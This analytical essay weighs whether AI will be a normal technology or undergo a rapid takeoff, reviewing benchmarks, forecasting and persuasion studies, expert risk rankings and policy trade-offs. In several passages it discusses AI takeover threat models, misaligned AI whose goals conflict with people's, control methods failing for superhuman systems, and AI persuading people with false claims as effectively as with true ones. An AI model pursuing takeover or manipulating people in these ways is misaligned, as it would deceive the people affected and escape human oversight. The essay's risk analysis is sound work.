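Slow adoption reduces one kind of misuse by giving attackers fewer AI systems to hijack. An attacker could take control of AI agents that read a hospital's email and order its drugs, and if thousands of organisations use the same model, a single flaw could expose them all. Staff who still know how to work without AI can also keep a ward open during an attack. A hospital might be safest if it adopts AI slowly for running its wards but quickly for securing its network.

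Misuse is probably the danger least tied to how fast the economy adopts AI. Mass job loss requires employers to deploy AI widely, and state surveillance requires an agency to buy a system and connect it to its records, but a fraudster needs only a laptop and a model that is free to download. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and skill, which would be just as hard to obtain if every office in the country used AI. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, and it can make things worse because organisations that are slow to adopt AI are often slow to adopt defences too.

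## What evidence would tell the two futures apart?

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted the joint essay that Asterisk published in November, and both camps revised it until it represented their views.

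The search failed because the two theories predict much the same events until around the time AI automates AI research, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect a sharp break. Before then, they think automating one part of research will mostly move the bottleneck to another, and industries will hand tasks to AI slowly as they learn to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow handover without the break. All five thought that in early 2029 people would probably still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

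They also agree on several policies. Since nobody has solved alignment and tests can miss faults, they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect that control methods that don't rely on alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so the agreement is firmest for current systems.

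### Benchmarks and ordinary tasks in December 2026

The joint essay says it is possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will beat human experts on all the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can work out without instructions. The best AI score was 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The prediction is therefore on course, and perhaps ahead of schedule.

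High benchmark scores do little to settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expected them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect scores to rise quickly can still expect advanced AI to arrive late if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Some benchmarks are also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

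AI still fails at some things people find easy. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the children's game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. In *AI #196*, Zvi reported that shopping by AI agents was growing rapidly by November, but he still found AI "remarkably bad" at writing. More shopping doesn't show that agents are reliable, and the prediction that they might still fail to book a flight to Paris covers the period to the end of 2029.

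The expectation about new science has held up less well. In the same newsletter, Zvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check. A person took part, and mathematics is unusually easy to check, so this is not quite the independent discovery the essay meant. But in July, Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that language models seemed "nowhere close" to great feats of scientific creativity, and that claim is now much harder to defend.

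AI may succeed on some hard problems and fail on ordinary ones because their results differ in how easily they can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when a computer can check the result easily and with few resources, AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can complete on METR's tests. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the length is a half to a third of that on METR's tests. Together, the estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between the two kinds of work. Success on work that is harder to check would be more convincing evidence of a takeoff.

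### Can AI forecast better than a trained team?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a trained team can already extract nearly all the useful information there is.

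Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant a biological limit, since better polls and tools, including AI, will improve human forecasts too. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because AI alone would have to beat a human team that can use the best AI available.

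Tournaments usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²), so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. That is like always giving the correct outcome a 72% chance instead of 68%. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants.

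Neither result contradicts the prediction. The superforecasters, who were trained, won, though many of the questions were not about geopolitics. Mantic's system beat many individuals but no team working together. Both results are more than a year old, so they are poor evidence of who would win in December 2026. Even a tie would not contradict the prediction, which fails only if AI clearly beats a trained team with ordinary tools on political questions.

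### Can AI persuade people to act against their interests?

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The closest test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and AISI. AI systems and people tried to change thousands of volunteers' views on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

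The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to act. Volunteers received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p.

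The donation test meets most of the prediction's terms. The fundraisers were trained, AI beat them by a wide margin, and people donated real money. But giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't clearly against anyone's self-interest, because many donors want to help and don't regret it afterwards. A closer test would have persuaders try to talk people into a worse phone contract, or into handing over money that benefits only the persuader. The result therefore doesn't refute the prediction as worded, but the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in April 2025.

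The study casts more doubt on the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected few tasks to resemble chess, but in these conversations speed seems to have made the difference. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

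The effects were also short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and its effect on a new donation was too small to detect. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so friends, doctors or politicians might do better than the people in the study. But repeated conversations might make AI's influence last longer.

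### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of the first year of its own AI 2027 scenario. It estimates that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
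| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The takeoff in the scenario begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), near the end of 2027, and lead to superintelligence by mid-2029. The authors moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

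The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to avoid giving it too much weight. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. AI's effect on the speed of research also scored very low, but mainly because the authors now think AI helped less in early 2025 than they had believed, as one of them explained in an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts. People who grade their own forecasts can be too generous, but these authors published every prediction and acknowledged an error in one of their original graphs.

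The scenario's predictions for 2026 are holding up better on revenue than on valuation. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The scenario also values that company at $2.5 trillion, but OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The scenario also predicted that AI would make research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it measures how much faster test scores are rising, so the match is partly a coincidence.

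If *AI 2027* predicted 2025 well, that is weak evidence for a takeoff in 2027, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected much the same progress before the predicted takeoff. Forecasting the technology is also easier than forecasting what people will do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was eerily accurate about AI itself but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. *AI 2027* depends heavily on its political chapters, which nobody can check against events yet.

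### Six indicators

The two camps said in November 2025 that they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures. The table lists six candidates.

| Indicator | If AI is a normal technology | If a rapid takeoff is coming | Latest reading | When the signal would come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research acceleration | AI helps most with work that is easy to check, and other steps then limit progress. | Progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over most of the work. | Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. | Early, but mainly to insiders |
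| Reliability over long tasks | It trails capability for many years. | It catches up within a few years, including on work that is hard to check. | It rose by 5–10 percentage points over about two years, far less than accuracy. | Early, if the tests keep up |
| Unsupervised use in high-stakes work | It spreads slowly, as rules and organisations change. | It stays rare, then spreads quickly once AI seems trustworthy. | Narayanan thinks general-purpose agents still need supervision in such work. | Late, perhaps after people could reverse it |
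| Productivity | It grows somewhat faster over decades. | It changes little at first, then surges. | US growth was 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. | Late |
| Robot output | It grows steadily, within the limits of factories and demand. | It doubles every year or faster, for many years. | Companies shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. | Very late |
| Gap between internal and public models | Competition keeps it to a few months. | It widens as companies keep their best systems for research. | Anthropic finished three models between July and October that it had not released by early November. | Possibly first, if companies disclose it |

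Research acceleration is probably the most useful of these. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or if it can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. By August, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research with only broad supervision. Redwood's results suggest that AI may already meet the second condition when the software is easy to check, but not on ordinary projects.

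AI's ability to complete long tasks is becoming harder to measure. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, while the original *AI 2027* model implied that AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a field. They regard such capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so a warning from HAL would not show that adoption will follow.

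Developers have begun to reveal a little about the gap between their internal and public models. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI has also begun to publish how well its models predict text during their initial training, and has proposed that other companies do the same. Such figures would show some kinds of hidden progress, but not improvements from later training.

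### How much should one result change a forecast?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a rapid takeoff. She then learns something that she considers twice as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't. Her new estimate is:

(0.30 × 2) / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.60 / 1.30 ≈ 46%

The factor of two is hard to choose because it depends on what the reader already believed. It might be right for someone who had expected AI to contribute little to AI research. Someone who already believed Anthropic's earlier report of a 1.7-fold acceleration has learned less from METR's study. If she considers METR's result only 1.2 times as likely under a takeoff as under slow adoption, her estimate of the probability of a takeoff rises from 30% to 34%. Applying a factor of two to each report would raise it to 63%, but would count much of the same evidence twice.

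This partly explains why people reacted so differently to METR's study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi suspects that many who changed their forecasts in November were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project's new forecast is higher. Christiano went further and warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like this has happened by the end of 2027, his forecast will look worse, but that alone won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it could happen.

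Narayanan and Kapoor think most news about AI capabilities should not change anyone's mind about their view, though they make an exception for self-improvement. They found it strange that people who were disappointed by GPT-5 became more sympathetic to the view, and said a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical. This position follows from their theory, but it also protects the theory from much of the evidence that its critics find most important.

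Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as partly a prescription, because they think people can choose between very different futures, including one like *AI 2027*. If governments let AI run armies and companies, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice. They couldn't use that defense for their prediction that barriers outside the laboratory will keep change slow even when companies and governments try to go fast.

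### Why economic data cannot rule out a takeoff

A takeoff could begin inside one company while customers, factories and government offices still used older models. Suppose a company automated its research on 1 January and reached superintelligence nine months later. The American government usually publishes first-quarter productivity figures in May and second-quarter figures in August or September. Only those two sets of figures would cover any of the takeoff and come out before it ended, and both would be based on firms that had never used the new systems.

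The company's sales might not be good evidence either. It has a limited number of chips, and any it uses for research can't serve customers, so revenue could slow just as research sped up. An analyst might mistake this for fading demand for AI. Revenue could also grow quickly because the products are useful, without any self-sustaining acceleration in research.

A year of normal productivity growth should therefore barely change a forecast. Suppose such a year is 95% likely if AI is a normal technology, and 90% likely if a takeoff will begin a year or two later. Seeing one would lower a 30% estimate of takeoff only to about 29% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.665)). Ten such years would be more informative, but that is too long to wait for someone who fears a takeoff in 2028.

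Economic data can still count against other claims. If companies had spent several years using AI that could do whole jobs and productivity had barely risen, forecasts of rapid economic change would look wrong. A surge in output would be strong evidence against slow adoption. But outsiders would learn little from either about the months when a laboratory's systems are improving fastest. For that, they need regular reports on how much research AI does, what the newest internal models can do and how much computing power goes into research. Sarma and colleagues warn that rivalry and fear of regulation could discourage any one company from sharing such information first, so governments may have to arrange for all of them to share it together.

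## How the dangers compare

Governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing each danger before they know how fast AI will advance. Most expert surveys are little help, because their questions are about AI risk as a whole.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

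For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the harm it would cause by 2030, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

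| Danger | Closest category in the study | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power concentration | Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Autonomous takeover | AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% |
| Job disruption | Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |
| Surveillance | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Over 5% | Over 5% |

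The order of the top rows is less certain than it looks because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 25% for power centralisation. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", scored 21.5%. It covers harm from misuse, misaligned AI and accidents, so part of it belongs in the first row and part in the third.

Surveillance is the hardest to rank because the experts rated it together with disinformation. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 22% included this combined category, close to the 24% for power centralisation and the 27% for weapons and cyberattacks.

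### What the ranking cannot show

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the raters varied from risk to risk. About 125 claimed expertise in misaligned AI and 66 in inequality and unemployment. If people tend to study what worries them, every figure may be too high, some by more than others.

The panel also came mostly from rich countries, with 79% of members in Europe or North America. Only nine worked at leading AI companies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

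The word "catastrophic" covers events of very different severity. A rich country could absorb a loss of $100 billion, which is about 0.1% of a year's world output. The end of democracy everywhere might last for centuries. Since both count as catastrophes, the percentages are little help in judging which danger is worst.

Averages can also hide deep disagreement. According to a summary of comments shown to the panel, some experts thought AI could not have goals of its own, while others thought misaligned AI was unlikely to cause a disaster but could do so very quickly. Perhaps few of them had an estimate close to the average of 17%.

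The figures also can't be added up, because a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but the researchers warned against combining the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

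The study suggests that experts see several serious dangers as about equally likely over five years. It is weak evidence about slower dangers, such as gradual disempowerment, and the experts answered before the hacking incidents of 2026.

### What AI researchers fear about automated research

A list of harms can also miss a cause that several of them share. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared society would not adapt in time.

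The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the concerns people raised most often, but it came up in only six interviews by the researchers' count, the same number as the loss of jobs or human relevance. The interviews therefore support the claim that speed makes many dangers worse, but not a particular ranking of those dangers.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Ten joined through personal contacts or recommendations, some made through an AI safety training programme.

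Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at these companies, which need to impress investors. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which gives some support to the company researchers' view but doesn't show that AI research could run without people.

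### Why people who agree on the facts rank dangers differently

Koçak and colleagues traced about two thirds of the underlying disagreements between podcast guests about existential risk to forecasts or beliefs about cause and effect, and only 11% to values. For disagreements about jobs, the figures were 86% and 7%.

Many guests who seemed to disagree about jobs did not contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs could not both be true, compared with 37% on jobs. For example, AI could create more jobs than it destroys even if many workers never recover.

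Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Evidence could settle their disagreements about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will find new work without help. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms, which is a question of values that employment figures cannot settle.

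Ranking dangers depends more on values than assessing a single danger does, because it requires deciding, for example, how many lost careers are as bad as a small chance of losing control of AI forever.

### A likely harm against a permanent one

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose a recoverable harm has a size of 1 and a 60% chance of happening, so its expected harm is 0.6. An irreversible harm has a size of 100. It is larger in expectation if its probability, p, satisfies:

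100p > 0.6, or p > 0.6%

The figure of 100 is a judgement. Suppose the irreversible harm does ten times as much immediate damage, and someone multiplies by ten again because it can never be undone, which gives 100. Someone who gives permanence no extra weight would use 10, and someone who cares a great deal about future generations might use 1,000.

How much people can do about each harm matters too. Suppose a government could spend a sum to lower the probability of the recoverable harm from 60% to 45%, which would prevent 0.15 units of expected harm. The last column shows how far the same sum would have to lower the probability of the irreversible harm, starting from 3%, to prevent as much expected harm.

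| Size given to the irreversible harm | Probability above which it is the larger harm | Expected harm at 3% | Reduction that does as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.3 | From 3% to 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3 | From 3% to 2.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 30 | From 3% to 2.985% |

If the irreversible harm has a size of 100, its expected damage is five times that of the recoverable harm. But if the money could lower the probability of the irreversible harm only from 3% to 2.97%, spending it on the recoverable harm would do five times as much good.

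This reasoning is unreliable when the probabilities are small. Nobody can measure whether a policy has reduced the risk of takeover from 3% to 2.985%, so a large enough weight on permanence could justify almost any spending. The 3% might also be wrong by a factor of 100. At 0.03%, an irreversible harm of size 100 would be only a twentieth as large in expectation as the recoverable one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates but not to assume that the risk is below 0.6%.

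Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily people could reduce each risk. Experts gave lower estimates when they assumed pragmatic measures, but the size of the fall is not a reliable guide to this, because the larger risks had more room to fall and each expert could imagine a different set of measures.

Extra effort may also achieve more where governments have done little. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that policymakers respond quickly to hacking and other security threats, but much less urgently to AI's effects on work and the concentration of power. If so, an extra million spent on monitoring power concentration might achieve more than a million spent on cyber defence, though schools and small hospitals still lack the money to defend themselves.

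### Five dangers in three futures

The table rates each danger in three futures: slow adoption with gradual progress, a rapid takeoff, and fast progress with slow adoption. The third is worth taking seriously because half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research to themselves. Each rating is a judgement that combines likelihood and severity.

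| Danger | Slow adoption | Rapid takeoff | Fast progress, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | High: attackers need few permissions, but defenders have some time between new capabilities. | Very high: new methods of attack arrive faster than people can distribute vaccines or install fixes. | Very high if models leak or spread: attackers gain strong AI while hospitals run old software. |
| Surveillance | High: one police force can buy the technology without waiting for the economy. | Very high: AI can also carry out much of the work that follows, so a ruler needs fewer officers. | High: security agencies may adopt AI long before courts and legislatures do. |
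| Job disruption | Moderate: most of the harm falls on young people whom employers never hire. | Very high: many occupations shrink together, leaving displaced workers few places to go. | Low at first: firms still employ people, but layoffs could come suddenly once barriers fall. |
| Power concentration | Moderate to high: leaders still need staff who can refuse, though surveillance weakens opponents. | Very high: a lead of a few months could become decisive. | Very high: a few insiders have advice and weapons designs that nobody outside can match or inspect. |
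| Autonomous takeover | Low: AI has limited authority, and developers have time to learn from failures. | Very high if alignment is unsolved: developers have little time to test each model before the next. | Moderate to high: AI lacks robots and permissions, but could work through human allies or wait. |

The danger of takeover varies most from one future to another, so its ranking depends most on the forecast. Misuse and surveillance are serious in every column. A government that doesn't know which future is coming therefore has good reason to start with those two, while someone confident of a rapid takeoff would put more effort into alignment and limits on power.

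Power concentration and misuse would be far more dangerous in the last column's scenario than in the first's. The two are easy to confuse because daily life would look much the same in both.

### When remedies conflict

Suppose a model could help design both vaccines and viruses. If the law allowed only two companies and a ministry to use it, a terrorist would have to steal it or trick one of them. But those three organisations would have an ability nobody else could match. Publishing the model's weights would let universities, small countries and opposition parties use it, as well as the terrorist.

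Giving several independent institutions access reduces this conflict. Research hospitals could work on vaccines, while courts and legislatures used similar systems to examine the government's actions. Somebody would still have to decide which institutions qualified, and a government could exclude its critics. The best balance also depends on the capability. Restriction is easier to justify for virus design than for reading government contracts, where wide access mostly helps people check those in power.

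Preventing takeover can conflict with preventing surveillance. Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcing "red lines", limits on AI that would trigger a major response if crossed, would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Developers that want to catch people planning attacks already face a milder version of this problem, because they have to monitor what their users ask.

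Another conflict arises because a democracy might race to build powerful AI first so that a dictatorship can't dominate it. Success would reduce that danger, but racing would leave developers less time for safety tests, making takeover more likely, and the few people in charge of the winning project would hold enormous power at home. In the Delphi study, experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7% when they assumed pragmatic measures, one of the largest falls. They apparently thought races could be managed, although one researcher told Field and colleagues that checking compliance with an international limit would be "a nightmare".

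Making AI more obedient lowers the risk of an AI takeover but helps an operator who wants to seize power. If developers instead trained it to refuse illegal orders, they would need to be sure that it refused for the right reasons and still accepted correction.

The experts in the Delphi study gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing nearly all the risks. This makes sense for hacking or misaligned AI, where they have the necessary skills and authority. It is awkward for power concentration, because they are the organisations most likely to gain too much power. Even a perfectly safe model would not stop its owner from dominating a market, and the study team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests competition policy and labour protections alongside safeguards in the models.

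Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Protecting model weights from theft makes misuse harder and denies rivals a shortcut, but still lets developers give outsiders supervised access. More secure hospital computer networks help against both human and AI attackers. The audits and whistleblower protections that both camps accept make it harder to hide a misaligned system or a plot.

### Two ways to be wrong

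If a government fails to prepare for a takeoff that does come, the harm could be permanent, and there may be no time to build an inspection agency once AI research has sped up. Preparing for a takeoff that never comes is the less serious mistake, which is a strong argument for some preparation even if a takeoff is unlikely.

Unnecessary preparation has drawbacks too. Rules that delay AI also delay any medicines it would have helped to discover. Licences can protect established companies from competitors. If officials warn of a rapid takeoff every year and none comes, people may ignore a later warning that is right.

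Preparing for the wrong danger can also draw attention away from others. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. This is a reasonable worry because attention is limited. But controls on AI weapons would reduce the risks of coups and takeover as well as present harms, so the two concerns compete less than she implies.

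The harm done by preparing also depends on the measures chosen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a measure does 1 unit of harm whether or not a takeoff comes, and prevents 20 units if one does. It is worth taking if the chance of a takeoff is above 5% (1 / 20). Now suppose the measure gives the government emergency powers, and there is a 2% chance that the government never gives them up, which would do 100 units of harm. The measure's expected harm rises to 3 units (1 + 0.02 × 100), so it is worth taking only if the chance of a takeoff is above 15% (3 / 20). The irreversibility argument can therefore count against a precaution as well as for it.

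Disclosure rules, better security and outside audits are justified even if the danger is quite unlikely, because they are inexpensive and governments can repeal them. A long halt to AI development or strict licensing of every powerful model needs much stronger evidence, or safeguards such as an expiry date and court review. One researcher told Field and colleagues that limits could hold back beneficial work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Governments can partly avoid this problem by hiring inspectors and passing reporting laws now, and using their most restrictive powers only if specific evidence appears.

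Many AI researchers seem willing to accept some delay. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is notable because their work depends on the field, but the result combines support for slowing development with support for stopping it, which are very different policies.

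On Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the speed of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks that alignment research would not keep up once the explosion began, and that a complete halt is unrealistic.

His argument is strongest for takeover, but even there it holds only if alignment research on weaker systems turns out to be useless for stronger ones. If some of that research carries over, the extra years could decide whether people keep control. Either way, the extra time would help with other dangers. A hospital that needs a year to secure its network could finish in time, and a legislature could pass a law on who may command an automated police force. But the two extra years would help very little if governments spent them waiting for proof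 that a takeoff was coming.
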